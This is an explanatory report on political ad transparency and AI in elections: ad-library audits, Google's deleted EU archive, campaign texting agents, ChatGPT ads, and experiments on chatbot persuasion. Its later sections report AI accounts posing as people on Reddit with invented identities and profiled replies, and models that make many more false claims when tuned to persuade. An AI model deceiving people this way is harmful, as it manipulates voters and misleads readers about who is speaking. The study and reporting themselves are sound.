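In *Full Disclosure* (2024), the non-profit Mozilla and the research firm CheckFirst tested the ad libraries that the Digital Services Act had just made compulsory. In December 2023 and January 2024, they captured 100 ads at random on each platform, then searched for them in the platform's library a day later by keyword or advertiser.

| Platform | Share of captured ads found in its library |
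|---|---|
| YouTube, LinkedIn, Snapchat, X | 100% |
| AliExpress | 99% |
| Pinterest | 87% |
| Instagram, TikTok | 83% |
| Bing | About 75% |
| Google Search | 67% |
| Facebook | 65% |

Some of the missing ads may have been added later, as Mozilla notes that Google can take two or three days to add an ad. Mozilla also notes that Google Search assembles some ads from interchangeable pieces of text, which makes an exact match difficult. On Booking.com, the testers had trouble matching any ads because so many looked alike.

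A library could score well and still be hard to use. X's library contained every ad in the sample, but it was a spreadsheet that took five to ten minutes to load and linked to each ad instead of showing its content. Google's library had no keyword search, so users had to know the advertiser's name or web domain. Snapchat's required the advertiser's exact name. The testers were also looking for ads they had already seen. Somebody looking for ads they haven't seen depends much more on being able to search by subject.

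Facebook's library allowed keyword searches and downloads, but many of its intended users could not use them fully. Of twelve journalists who described their work with it in 2020, ten lacked the technical skill to use the API. Some preferred to collect ads from volunteers through browser plug-ins.

Missing data fields can make ad libraries hard to search, even for a skilled team. Before the 2024 US elections, New York University's Center for Social Media and Politics (CSMaP) and its partners began an archive of political material made with AI. Google and Meta both require some political advertisers to disclose digitally created content, and both show users a label. The researchers planned to download the ads and filter them by that label, but the downloadable data did not include it, according to CSMaP's *When it Comes to Understanding AI's Impact on Elections* (2025). Research assistants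 had to open the ads one at a time and look for a small grey line that read "digitally created".

The finished archive held 71 examples. They came from several sources, including news reports and submissions from the public, so fewer than 71 were labelled ads. The team also asked political consultants for material, but they sent very little. The archive included cases that the national press had not covered, such as county and state campaigns that disclosed AI in their video ads. But the total is a poor guide to how much AI material campaigns produced, because it mostly reflects how many examples a few people could find by hand. CSMaP argues that a single yes-or-no column in the data would solve the problem.

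### The EU withdrawal and the lost archive

All the libraries discussed so far depend on platforms being willing to carry political ads and keep the old ones. In October 2025, as the EU's new rules on political advertising took effect, Google and Meta stopped accepting political and social issue ads in the EU. Indicator, a publication about digital investigations, reported on 14 October that Google had deleted its entire archive of EU political ads without warning. Who Targets Me, a British organisation that studies online political advertising, noticed the deletion first.

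Google blamed the law's "operational challenges and legal uncertainties". It said the definition of political advertising was too broad to apply reliably at scale, and that the company lacked dependable data on local elections in the 27 member states. Meta called the requirements unworkable and described the law as a threat to personalised advertising. It objected particularly to the limits on targeting and delivery, which it said would make ads less relevant to users.

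Sam Jeffers, the director of Who Targets Me, told Indicator that the companies' decision affected much more than election campaigns. Meta's EU ban covers ads about social issues such as health, the economy, crime and the environment, so charities can lose a way to raise money and advocacy groups can lose a way to reach the public. Jeffers thought Google objected partly because of the work involved, since it would have had to verify many more advertisers and cover local elections that its library had always left out.

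Google's complaint about the definition has some support. Researchers who checked Facebook's flagged ads could not agree on almost a quarter of them, even using Facebook's own definition. But Google's reasons concern future ads and do not explain why it deleted the old ones. In 2024 Mozilla had praised Google and Meta for keeping six years of ads, while warning that the Digital Services Act required them to keep only one year's worth.

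Meta kept its older EU ads but removed some of the detail. According to Jeffers, users can no longer see targeting information or an advertiser's daily spending, only the total since 2019. Europe's central repository is unlikely to make up for these losses, since two of the largest publishers no longer have new political ads to file there.

A ban can also remove political ads from the record without stopping them. Facebook paused political advertising in the United States after the November 2020 election. Le Pochat and colleagues found that 1,018 pages that had previously declared their political ads ran 71,426 undeclared ads in the months after the vote. Five of these advertisers, which sold T-shirts with political slogans or campaigned on civil rights and the environment, were among those with the most flagged ads in the study. Facebook caught only 3% of the five advertisers' ads from that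 period. It is not known whether the same is happening in the EU.

### Did publicity change how campaigns behave?

The evidence on this is thin. Nobody has shown that the deterrence Leerssen and colleagues thought possible happens on any scale.

The most encouraging figures are on compliance with disclosure rules. Between May 2018 and June 2019, Facebook had to flag 9.7% of the political ads in its American library because the advertiser had not declared them. In the later audit, which covered many countries, the figure was 1.7%. Le Pochat and colleagues think advertisers may have become more aware of the policy and more willing to follow it. Facebook may also have got better at stopping undeclared ads before they ran, which would lower the figure even if advertisers behaved the same. Either way, the improvement is in labelling, and a correctly labelled ad can still mislead people.

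Facebook's enforcement had only a modest effect on the 75 pages with the most flagged ads. Afterwards, 22 declared more of their ads, but 12 of those soon went back to declaring fewer. Another 48, mostly news aggregators, hardly reacted. The other five declared their ads until the election and then stopped declaring them, and all 75 kept advertising. The pages were responding to enforcement, though, rather than to bad publicity.

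Publicity about targeting seems to have had little effect on advertisers. Campaigns spent millions of dollars on proxy interests in the autumn of 2022, about five months after Meta began publishing their targeting criteria. They might have spent even more if the criteria had stayed private. The contradictory ads about Kamala Harris appeared six years after the first libraries opened, so the risk of exposure did not deter their sponsor.

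Press reports sometimes get an ad removed, usually when it breaks the law or a platform's rules, but only after people have seen it. To measure deterrence, researchers would need to know which ads campaigns decided not to run, or at least compare campaigns' ads before and after a library opened. The second approach is difficult because there is no full public record of ads from before 2018, which is the problem the libraries were supposed to solve. The recordings that Kim and colleagues made in 2016 are a rare exception, but they cover only the last weeks of one election.

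## Where do AI systems already send political messages that only one person sees?

During the 2026 US midterms, campaign chatbots texted some voters, and others asked ChatGPT or Claude about the candidates on their ballots. Companies can now buy ads beneath ChatGPT's answers, though not political ones so far. A research team had already shown on Reddit, a discussion site, that AI-written arguments can pass for ordinary people's posts. These cases differ in who wants to persuade the reader and who keeps a copy of what the reader saw.

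### Campaigns that text voters

A campaign agent is an AI system that a campaign or its vendor sets up to talk with voters. Most exchanges start as an ordinary mass text. Eric Wilson, a Republican strategist, told NPR in *Getting campaign text messages ahead of midterms?* (2026) that a human writes and sends the first message in almost all cases, and the AI takes over when the voter replies. Convos, a vendor, advises clients to open with a sentence, an introduction and a question. Its chief executive, Tom Carroll, says the agent then answers within 30 seconds, in any language.

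An early large-scale use of AI agents to text voters was in Wisconsin's Supreme Court election in April 2026. Defend Our Courts, an outside group that supported the liberal candidate Chris Taylor, hired Convos to text voters it had identified as undecided. One message introduced the sender as a virtual assistant and asked whether the recipient had any questions about Taylor's record. According to Wisconsin Public Radio's *Thousands of Voters Chatted with AI Bot Before WI Supreme Court Election* (2026), the group texted more than 1.1 million people and over 10,000 replied, or about 1%. Taylor won by such a wide margin that the result is not evidence that the texts worked. Her campaign said it could not control what outside groups did.

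The client supplies the information the agent uses to answer voters. For Convos, this includes candidate biographies, platforms, policies and event details, according to Campaigns & Elections' *A Startup Wants Voters to Text With an AI Agent*. Another product, IONCandidate, replies in the candidate's own voice. Its persona is based on the candidate's platform, voting record and approved messaging, and staff take over the more sensitive or complex exchanges, according to Mitchell (2026) in *aKillion & Subtext launch AI texting tool for campaigns*.

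Carroll told Wisconsin Public Radio that his product differs from ChatGPT because it relies only on data from the client. That limits the facts and arguments the agent can use, but it does not determine the exact wording. A system that can answer any question in any language is unlikely to choose from a list of approved replies.

NPR reports that these agents also learn what each voter wants from a representative, and that campaigns use this to shape later messages. KSL's *Political campaigns are using AI to talk you into voting for candidates* reports that Convos tells its clients which questions, concerns and frustrations come up most often. The number stays open for the rest of the campaign, so a voter can ask another question weeks later. A volunteer at the door might write down "worried about rent", whereas the agent has the voter's own sentences. Commercial voter files contain only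 estimates of much of this, and Igielnik and colleagues found that some of the estimates are poor.

Vector Political, another vendor, gave NPR the fullest figures. By July it had sent 2.5 million texts in 2026 and held between 20,000 and 30,000 conversations, or roughly one for every 80 to 125 texts. The company also said that 5–10% of people respond, and that 10–20% of those exchange ten or more texts. These response rates are hard to reconcile with the number of conversations unless the company texts each person several times or does not count every reply as a conversation. Vector has a product to sell, but its figures, like the Wisconsin numbers, indicate that only a small minority of the people these campaigns text have so far received individually written replies. The rest see only the opening text, which the sender can write in advance and a library could store like an ordinary ad.

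The number of campaigns using the technology is hard to establish. Convos worked with 10 in 2025 and was aiming for more than 100 in 2026. By July it had about half that number. Vendors say their clients avoid publicity. Marty Santalucia, a partner at Vector Political, told NPR that candidates want to protect their "secret sauce" and are unsure how the public will react. Ace Parsi, a Democrat running for Congress in West Virginia, was an exception. He told CBS News that he was "personally pretty against AI" but had decided to use it because it could help voters feel his campaign was listening.

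After an exchange, the voter has a copy on her phone. The vendor also needs one, at least for a while, because the agent has to refer back to earlier messages and the client expects a report. The campaign may receive the full conversation log or only a summary. More than one company may handle the messages, as with IONCandidate, where aKillion provides the AI software and Subtext provides the texting system. The telephone carrier transmits every text but does not necessarily keep the words.

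The company that developed the underlying model may also receive the conversation, if the vendor sends it there to generate a reply. OpenAI's *Political Campaigning Restrictions* prohibits public-facing campaign chatbots and automated campaign texts. It also prohibits messages written for individual voters, even if a person reviews each one before it goes out. These rules apply to all users, not only official campaigns, but they allow internal memos, research summaries and drafts of speeches that a person will deliver. A vendor that follows them must use another company's model or run one itself. If it runs its own, no outside provider needs to see the conversation.

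Outsiders mostly depend on voters to share what they received. Wisconsin Public Radio could quote the opening text because somebody had passed on a copy. A journalist would need many volunteers or the vendor's cooperation to assemble a fair sample of the 10,000 conversations that followed. The voter's copy also may not show who was behind the message. Stefanie Party, a voter in Cleveland who gets up to five political texts a day, told NPR, "You really can't tell who they're coming from." Some states now require campaigns to disclose that a bot is writing, but that disclosure may not tell the voter who is paying for it.

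### Advertisers inside ChatGPT

OpenAI began testing ads in ChatGPT in the United States on 9 February 2026. It shows them to adults on the free plan and the low-cost Go plan. By 11 August it had added the United Kingdom, Mexico, Brazil, Japan and South Korea, according to OpenAI's *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026). A week later, in *ChatGPT Ads expands across Europe* (2026), the company announced that it would add 31 European countries by the end of the month. By then tens of thousands of marketers had used the ad system, and OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026) put the system's revenue at an annual rate of $1 billion.

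Ads in ChatGPT look conventional. Each has a headline, a short description, an image and a link, and appears with a label below the chatbot's answer. The advertiser writes the ad beforehand, and many people can see the same one. OpenAI says the ads run on separate systems from the chat model and do not influence its answers.

ChatGPT's ad matching uses much more intimate information than the ad itself suggests. *Ads in ChatGPT: The Basics*, OpenAI's guide for advertisers, says that an advertiser can supply "context hints", which describe the conversations or topics where its product might be relevant. A heating company could describe conversations about replacing a boiler. OpenAI's software then compares those hints, the ad's text and the page it links to with what the user is discussing and seems to want. If the user has left personalisation on, the software can also draw on past chats and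 ChatGPT's stored memories of them. When several ads fit, an auction weights each bid by the ad's expected relevance, and the price the winner pays depends on the competing bids.

Facebook's advertisers worked with the same division between targeting and delivery, but OpenAI can base delivery on what a person has just written. The hints do not guarantee that an ad will appear in a particular conversation. OpenAI has also added two more familiar tools, location targeting and custom audiences. It started with a simpler system in Europe. PPC Land's *ChatGPT Free and Go users in Europe face ads* quotes a notice telling users that ads there would not be personalised at first, and would depend on the current topic and limited details such as general location and device type.

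Political campaigns cannot use any of this for now. OpenAI's *Ad policies* (2026), updated on 20 November, disallows ads for or against candidates, parties, public policies or positions on contested social issues. The ban also covers encouragement to vote and all ads from government bodies, so an election office could not advertise polling station opening times. OpenAI also keeps all ads out of conversations that involve political campaigning or persuasion. The company says these rules are for an early phase and that it may accept more categories of ads later.

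A ban on political ads still depends on recognising them. OpenAI reviews advertisers, ads and landing pages mostly with automated systems, sends some cases to people, and acknowledges that some ads will get through. Facebook missed most of the undeclared ads from clearly political pages, which is a reason for caution. A newer system that checks every ad before it runs may do better, but outsiders will need a way to check whether it does.

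The EU should soon have a public repository of the ads shown in ChatGPT. On 31 August the Commission classed ChatGPT as a very large online search engine, so the Digital Services Act's rules on ad libraries now apply to it. OpenAI got four months to open the repository, according to The Next Web's *ChatGPT Ads hits $1B annualised*, so it is due at about the end of 2026. Because the Act also covers commercial advertising, the repository should include political ads that OpenAI mistook for ordinary ones.

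OpenAI holds both the ad and the conversation that led to it. The advertiser sees its own ad, totals such as views, clicks and spending, and anything a user chooses to send it through the ad, but not the chat. Users have their chat history, and OpenAI's *Ads in ChatGPT* describes controls that let them see past ads and the topics OpenAI used to choose those ads. They can also delete this advertising data, which OpenAI then removes from its servers within 30 days.

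### Voters who ask an assistant

With a general assistant, the voter usually starts the conversation. Mia Taylor, a voter in Los Angeles County, photographed her ballot, which listed dozens of local contests, and asked Claude, "So, who do I vote for here?" Claude first refused, according to a New York Times story in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), which explains that the main assistants are trained to avoid political answers that could expose biases. Taylor, who describes herself as a liberal Democrat, then asked more pointedly.

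Surveys disagree about how many people do this, largely because they ask different things.

| Survey in 2026 | People asked | Finding |
|---|---|---|
| Verasight, April | 1,000 US adults | 56% never use chatbots to inform themselves about politics |
| Change Research for Caucus AI, May | 1,892 registered voters | 15% plan to seek political information from chatbots |
| Pew Research Center, 12–18 October | 5,273 US adults | 8% use chatbots to find information about the 2026 elections |

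The Pew figure, from *Pew finds 8% of U.S. adults use AI chatbots for election information* (2026), is the most useful of these because Pew had the largest sample and asked about a specific election just before it took place. People in that survey most often wanted to know candidates' positions or to check facts. Verasight asked about politics in general, and its *Views on AI in elections* (2026) also found that 63% of adults were uncomfortable using a chatbot to help choose a candidate. Cameron Hickey, who heads the National Conference on Citizenship, gave a higher estimate, telling Reuters that about 25% of eligible voters had asked a chatbot about a candidate when deciding how to vote.

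Even 8% of American adults is more than 20 million people. NOTUS's *Democrats Are Getting Some Answers to Their Chatbot Problems* cites an August estimate that chatbots receive 650,000 political questions a week. At that rate, 20 million people would need more than seven months to ask one question each. Either the estimate is too low or questions became much more frequent as the election approached. Neither figure includes everyone who reads AI-written political text without looking for it. In *Who's Asking AI About the 2026 Election?*, Caucus AI (2026) expected far more voters to come across such text in the summaries that now appear with search results.

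Campaigns have begun trying to influence the answers AI assistants give, though often no campaign has any part in them. An assistant that searches the web bases its reply partly on passages from the pages it finds, so a campaign can change the reply by changing what the assistant is likely to find. Consultants call this generative engine optimisation, after search engine optimisation, the older practice of getting a website to rank higher on Google.

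Visigent, a firm in Austin, Texas, made a sales pitch to Mike Minogue, the Republican challenger to the governor of Massachusetts. Reuters saw the leaked slides and described them in *US political candidates tailor messages for AI models used by voters* (2026), which ran in The Jerusalem Post. Visigent proposed hundreds of policy pages designed for chatbots, along with YouTube and Reddit content and paid placements on websites that chatbots already cite. It would then track the major chatbots' answers and keep changing the content until those answers reflected Minogue's platform. Minogue's campaign did not respond to Reuters, so it is unclear whether it accepted the proposal. Visigent says it has six political campaigns as clients but will not name them.

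Much of this work is harmless, and some of it helps voters. Marketplace's *Candidates campaign for AI attention* (2026) describes a candidate for a Denver-area transit board who found that chatbots did not recognise the race. He got himself and his opponents profiles on Ballotpedia, an election information site, so that it would list the contest. Clear writing on a campaign's own pages may be enough to affect what chatbots cite. In the research that NOTUS describes, a marketing platform compared answers about Georgia's two Senate candidates and found that chatbots kept citing Jon Ossoff's campaign pages, which it called detailed and clearly labelled. A Democratic-aligned public relations firm commissioned the study and used it to advise campaigns, so the firm had an interest in finding that such work is effective.

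Paid placements are more troubling. A campaign that pays for an article on a website the chatbot cites has no dealings with the chatbot's provider, so the provider cannot ask who is paying, as Facebook can with its advertisers. The article is public, and the chatbot may link to it, but a voter who reads the answer may see no sign that a campaign paid for part of it.

Only the user and the provider have the chatbot's answer, which is on the provider's servers and normally in the user's chat history. The campaign does not know what she asked. Firms such as Visigent, and non-profit tools such as CampSight, which found the gap in the Denver race, rely on chatbots' answers to their own questions. Those answers may differ from what a real voter reads, especially if the assistant remembers earlier conversations with her. McQue (2026) reports in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers* that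 chatbots have got voting facts wrong and recommended candidates, but a voter who gets such an answer cannot easily tell whether others got the same one.

### Bots that pose as people

In the last kind of deployment, anyone can read the messages, but readers don't know who wrote them or how. Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich used dozens of accounts to post AI-written comments on r/changemyview, a Reddit forum where people state an opinion and invite others to argue against it. They wanted to test whether AI could change people's minds in a real discussion. The forum's rules prohibit undisclosed bots, and the researchers told the moderators only after collecting the data.

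The accounts posted 1,783 comments. Some took sides on political questions, including one that blamed the West for the war in Ukraine, according to The Decoder's *Researchers used AI to manipulate Reddit users, scrapped study after backlash*. Others invented a life story to support the argument. 404 Media's *Researchers Secretly Ran a Massive, Unauthorized AI Persuasion Experiment on Reddit Users* describes accounts posing as a sexual assault survivor, a trauma counsellor and a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter. For some comments, the researchers also had a language model read the earlier posts of the person who had started the discussion and guess their age, gender, ethnicity, location and politics, then tailored the reply to those guesses.

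People on the forum award a symbol called a delta to comments that change their view, and the AI accounts received 137, according to The Decoder. The people who awarded them did not know they were talking to software, or that some replies were based on profiles of them. A human reviewed the comments before they were posted, as Willison (2025) notes in *Unauthorized Experiment on CMV Involving AI-generated Comments*, but the accounts still used false identities.

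Reddit said it had not known about the experiment, which it called improper and highly unethical. Its chief lawyer said the company was considering legal action, according to 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment*. Engadget's *Researchers secretly experimented on Reddit users with AI-generated comments* (2025) reports that the university opened an investigation and the researchers decided not to publish their results.

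The researchers were not trying to elect a candidate, and they eventually told the moderators what they had done. A campaign or a foreign government could run the same operation and never disclose it. Chatbots could also pass on the content of its posts to people who don't use the forum, since, according to the Visigent pitch, they rely heavily on Reddit as a source.

For months, Reddit stored every comment and the forum's readers could see them, but nobody publicly connected them to the university. The researchers had the missing evidence, which was the list of accounts, the instructions to the model and the guesses about each person. If they used an outside company's model, that company would also have received the instructions, but it might not have known that the replies were going to Reddit.

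| Deployment | Sponsor | Who can see the message | Who holds a record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Campaign agent | A campaign or outside group | The voter, the vendor and possibly the campaign | The voter and the vendor; the campaign, in full or in summary; possibly the model provider and the carrier |
| Ad in ChatGPT | An advertiser, but not a political one under current rules | Every user OpenAI matches with the ad | OpenAI has the ad and the conversation; the advertiser has the ad and totals; the user has the chat and an ad history |
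| General assistant | Often nobody; sometimes a campaign that has shaped the sources | The user and the provider | The user and the provider |
| Undisclosed forum bot | Whoever secretly runs the accounts | Anyone, but without its origin or tailoring | The forum has the posts; the people behind the accounts have the instructions and profiles; possibly the model provider |

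## How persuasive are these messages, and does tailoring them add anything?

In experiments with paid participants, a conversation of about ten minutes with an AI model moves people's opinions on a political issue by roughly 10 points on a 100-point scale. Tailoring contributes little of that. In the largest set of experiments, giving the model information about the participant added less than half a point. It is much less certain that voters outside a study would sit through such a conversation.

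In most of these experiments, participants first rate how far they agree with a statement, such as a proposal on immigration, from 0 to 100. Researchers then randomly assign some of them to read a persuasive message or talk with a persuasive chatbot. The rest form a control group, which often chats about something neutral. Everyone rates the statement again, and the effect is the gap between the groups' average ratings, in percentage points. An effect of 5 points could mean that everyone moved slightly or that a few people moved a long way, so it does not mean that 5% of voters switched sides.

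A campaign chatbot's reply differs from a leaflet in that software wrote it, it is part of a conversation, and it may draw on personal data. An experiment can measure the effect of each difference by changing one and holding the others constant.

### A single message written by AI

In *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models*, Hackenburg and Margetts (2024) had OpenAI's GPT-4 write 200-word messages on four policy issues. Messages written without personal data moved opinion by an average of 6.2 points compared with a control group. The effect ranged from about 12 points on sanctions against China to 1 point on renewable energy, which most participants already supported.

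Other experiments found smaller effects. Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, tested how well GPT-4 could persuade Americans about immigration (1,862 participants) and the teaching of controversial topics in schools (1,819). Every message and conversation opposed the participant's existing view, and most moved opinion by 2.5 to 4 points.

People can write messages that are about as persuasive as those written by AI models. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (Noels, Rogiers and colleagues, 2024), a survey since extended to October 2025, describes one experiment in which GPT-4's political messages were about as persuasive as those of professional consultants. In another, propaganda articles by the older GPT-3 were nearly as persuasive as human propaganda. For a single message, then, a campaign that switches from a good copywriter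 to an AI model mainly saves time and money.

### Adding a conversation

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) provides the clearest test of whether a conversation persuades people more than a written message. Between December 2024 and May 2025, 76,977 UK adults took part in three experiments covering 19 AI models and 707 political issues. Most participants talked with a model, but some only read a 200-word message it had written. Conversation moved opinion 2.9 points more than the message with GPT-4o (41% more) and 3.6 points more with GPT-4.5 (52% more). These figures imply that a message moved opinion by about 7 points and a conversation by about 10.

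In experiments by Argyle and colleagues, a six-turn conversation was no more persuasive than one generic message, even though the model also had the participant's background details. This may be partly because the researchers asked the model to imitate the way ordinary citizens try to persuade each other, and the whole exchange took a few minutes at most. A second version, which drew out participants' own doubts without offering arguments, was often the weakest. In the larger British experiments, by contrast, conversations lasted nine minutes on average, and many of the models were told to emphasise facts and evidence. Conversation seems to help because it lets the model say more, so a short or vague one may add nothing.

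A conversation gives a human persuader as much room to argue as it gives an AI model. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) therefore compared people and AI models arguing for the same ten UK policies through the same chat window. Across four experiments, 6,923 participants had 18,978 conversations. The human persuaders included four world debating champions and canvassers who had held a median of about 10,000 conversations in their careers. The best performers could win bonuses of up to £1,000.

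| Persuader | Shift in opinion, compared with a neutral chat |
|---|---|
| Ordinary members of the public | 4.7 points |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 points |
| Top performers in an online persuasion tournament | 7.2 points |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 points |
| Elite debaters after coaching against the AI | 9.7 points |
| AI models | About 13 to 14 points |

The AI models' advantage came from writing faster and at greater length. They replied in under a second with an average of 294 words, while the debaters took 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers held the AI to roughly the debaters' pace and message length, it did no better than the coached debaters.

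In *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, Chen, Kalla and Le (2026) compared chatbots with campaign ads in two experiments with 19,145 people. The experiments took place in August and November 2025 and used the leading models of the time. Talking to a chatbot raised the share of people in favour of letting illegal immigrants pay the lower tuition fees that state colleges charge residents by 20.3 percentage points. A campaign video of 30 to 60 seconds raised it by 13.5 points. Claude models persuaded the most people and Grok the fewest, but Grok still persuaded more people than the video did.

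On a second issue, the minimum wage, the chatbots' effect was 13.6 points. The video failed to load, so Chen and colleagues used a figure of 9.7 points from an earlier experiment, adjusted to 5.9 for differences between the samples, which makes this comparison weaker than the first. Neither comparison can show whether AI authorship or conversation made the difference, because the chatbot's side of a typical exchange contained more than 600 words and the video lasted under a minute. All these figures also measure the share of people who ended up on one side, so they look larger than figures for the average shift on a 100-point scale.

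Conversations with AI can also change people's opinions of candidates. In December 2025, *Nature* published experiments by Lin, Czarnek and colleagues on conversations about real elections in the United States, Canada and Poland. According to Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters*, brief chats moved potential voters in all three countries towards the candidate they liked less. Each conversation had three rounds, and part of the effect lasted more than a month, as Noels and colleagues report. Nature Asia (2025) notes that participants knew the AI would try to persuade them, so the effect did not depend on hiding the purpose.

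### What makes one model more persuasive than another

Larger models are slightly more persuasive. Hackenburg and colleagues gave a range of downloadable models the same basic training in conversation, so that they differed mainly in size. A tenfold increase in the computation used to build a model added 1.8 points. Among models that companies had trained further with their own methods, size made no reliable difference. Two versions of GPT-4o, released in August 2024 and March 2025, differed by 3.5 points, although they were probably the same size. OpenAI had changed the later stages of training between the two releases.

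The researchers also trained models to persuade. The method that worked used a second model, called a reward model, trained on 56,283 earlier conversations to predict how much a reply would shift someone's opinion. At each turn the chatbot drafted at least 12 replies and sent the one with the highest predicted effect. This added 2.3 points for open models and an average of 0.6 points for models that companies had already finished training. It raised the effect of Llama 3.1 8B, which is small enough to run on a laptop, from about 6 points to about 9, level with the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. A campaign vendor could therefore get a persuasive chatbot without using a leading company's model or following its usage rules.

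Instructions mattered about as much. The researchers assigned each conversation one of eight strategies, including storytelling and appeals to the participant's moral values. An instruction to supply facts and evidence had the largest effect, 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for a plain instruction to be as persuasive as possible. Appeals to moral values did worse than the plain instruction.

Persuasion seems to increase with the number of facts presented. Each extra checkable claim a model made was associated with a further 0.3-point shift in opinion. The comparison with human experts showed the same pattern. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasive effect. Unrestricted AI made about 37 checkable claims per conversation, and the slowed-down version made about 12.

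Chen and colleagues question part of this account. They reused the same instruction to supply facts and found that it did not increase persuasion overall. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok 4 did somewhat better with it, while GPT-5's persuasive effect fell from 20.4 points to 11.0. They also had a model rate 4,790 conversations for ten persuasive strategies. Urging people to do something, such as call their representative, had the strongest association with opinion change, while citing sources and numbers had no detectable association. These findings are only correlational, since a model may start urging action once someone already seems to agree. The evidence on the instruction is stronger because the researchers assigned it at random. The number of claims remains the best-supported explanation of how AI changes opinions, but telling models to use facts does not reliably make them more persuasive.

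### More claims and more false ones

The techniques that made models more persuasive usually made them less accurate. In the 2025 British experiments, a model with web search scored the truth of 466,769 claims from 0 to 100, and its scores agreed closely with those of professional fact-checkers on a sample. The researchers counted claims that scored above 50 as accurate, and 81% did. For the March 2025 version of GPT-4o, 62% of claims were accurate when it was instructed to supply facts, compared with 78% under other instructions. That version was also about 13 points less accurate overall than the August 2024 version, which was less persuasive.

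Hackenburg and colleagues then estimated the effect of combining the most persuasive model, training and instructions. Such a system would move opinion by 15.9 points, or 26.5 among people who initially disagreed. It would make 22 checkable claims per conversation, of which 30% would be inaccurate. The average conversation had 5.6 such claims, of which 16% were inaccurate, so the number of inaccurate claims would rise from about one to six or seven.

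The false claims do not seem to be what persuades people. When the researchers told one model to make up information, it made slightly more false claims and was no more persuasive. Training models to copy successful conversations raised their accuracy by 4.9 points without changing their effect on opinion. A model that has to make many claims may run out of true ones. If so, a developer could make a persuasive model more honest without making it any more or less persuasive.

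Audiences provide little pressure for accuracy. In the comparison with human experts, participants said whether they thought their partner had lied or made things up. Their answers had almost no relationship to the share of claims that were false (a correlation of 0.05, where 1 would be a perfect match). They also felt they had learned as much from false claims as from true ones. Some of the AI models were more accurate than the human persuaders and others were much less accurate, so voters' exposure to falsehoods depends heavily on which model a campaign chooses.

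One side's messages may also contain more errors than the other's. In a commentary on the *Nature* study, quoted by Nature Asia, Chiara Vargiu and Alessandro Nai warn of models "spreading uneven inaccuracies even under explicit instructions to remain truthful". They attribute this to imbalances in the models' knowledge. Rival campaigns could therefore give the same model the same instructions to be truthful and get different error rates.

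### What tailoring adds

Research on tailored political messages had produced mixed results before chatbots became common. According to Hackenburg and Margetts, Ben Tappin and colleagues reported in 2023 that targeting people by demographic and political traits beat other strategies, but only on some issues. Tappin's team tested messages in advance and used machine learning to work out which message suited each group.

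*The persuasive effects of political microtargeting* (Simchon, Edwards and Lewandowsky, 2024) reports four studies that matched political ads to personality. The first had 440 participants in the UK, and the others had about 800 each. Participants rated ten ads and answered questions about their openness to new experiences. They rated an ad as slightly more persuasive when its style matched their level of openness. The effect was clear for real Facebook ads, smaller for ads rewritten by ChatGPT, and not statistically significant for ads rewritten by GPT-3. The researchers measured how persuasive the ads seemed to participants and did not test whether anyone's opinion changed.

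Hackenburg and Margetts measured opinions and found that tailoring did not help. They gave GPT-4 up to nine facts about each participant, such as age and party. The tailored messages moved opinion by 4.8 points and the untailored ones by 6.2, a difference that could be due to chance. The tailored messages were clearly worse on China and NATO. Messages written for the wrong kind of person moved opinion by an average of 3.1 points. Using more facts about a participant made no detectable difference.

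*On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025) provides the strongest evidence for tailoring. In the study, 900 Americans took part in ten-minute online debates against either another person or GPT-4. Some opponents received the participant's gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment status and political affiliation. After debating GPT-4 with this information, participants had 81% higher odds of agreeing more with their opponent than after debating a person without it. GPT-4 without the data was not clearly better than a person, and human opponents with the data did no better than those without it.

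Odds are hard to compare with percentage points. In a simpler analysis, which Salvi and colleagues consider less suited to their data, GPT-4 with personal data had an advantage of 0.36 points over an ordinary human opponent on a scale from 1 to 5, or 9% of the scale's range. The odds estimate is also imprecise, and the true increase could plausibly be anywhere from 26% to 161%.

The British experiments of 2025 measured the effect of tailoring much more precisely. Hackenburg and colleagues tried three ways of using personal data. They put a participant's starting opinion and reasons for it into the model's instructions, trained models on conversations labelled with personal details, and trained a reward model to pick replies for a particular person. Tailoring added 0.43 points on average, and no method added more than 1 point in any experiment.

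| Experiment | Format | Personal data | Effect of tailoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simchon and colleagues | Short ads | One personality trait | Slightly higher ratings in three of four studies |
| Hackenburg and Margetts | One 200-word message | Up to nine demographic and political facts | 1.4 points lower, possibly by chance |
| Argyle and colleagues | One message | Demographics and political views | No detectable difference |
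| Salvi and colleagues | Timed debate | Six demographic and political facts | About 1.5 times the odds of greater agreement, compared with untailored GPT-4 |
| Hackenburg and colleagues | Conversation, seven turns on average | Starting opinion and reasons, sometimes with nine further facts | 0.43 points higher |

### Why the results on tailoring differ

Some of the disagreement is only apparent. Argyle and colleagues could reliably detect only differences of about 1.5 to 2 points or more, so a true gain of 0.43 points would have looked like no gain. Small studies can also overestimate an effect by chance, and Salvi's team divided 900 people among 12 conditions, while the British experiments had tens of thousands of participants.

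Differences in the data partly explain why tailoring helped in some studies and not in others. A person's age and party give only a rough idea of which argument will work, and GPT-4 had to guess the rest. Hackenburg and Margetts suggest that it may misjudge what members of a group believe, or treat them as more alike than they are, and so write something that feels stereotyped. Tappin's team had an advantage because it had tested how different groups responded to each message. But Salvi and colleagues gave GPT-4 much the same kind of facts as Hackenburg and Margetts did, and tailoring helped in their debates.

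A more likely reason is how strong the untailored version already was. Salvi and colleagues limited GPT-4 to one or two sentences at each of the three stages of the debate, so it had room for only one or two arguments. Information about the opponent could help it select good ones. Salvi and colleagues suspect that this selection explains their result, since the tailored and untailored texts were otherwise similar in style. A model that can make 30 claims in a conversation may not need to be selective, because one of them will probably suit the listener anyway.

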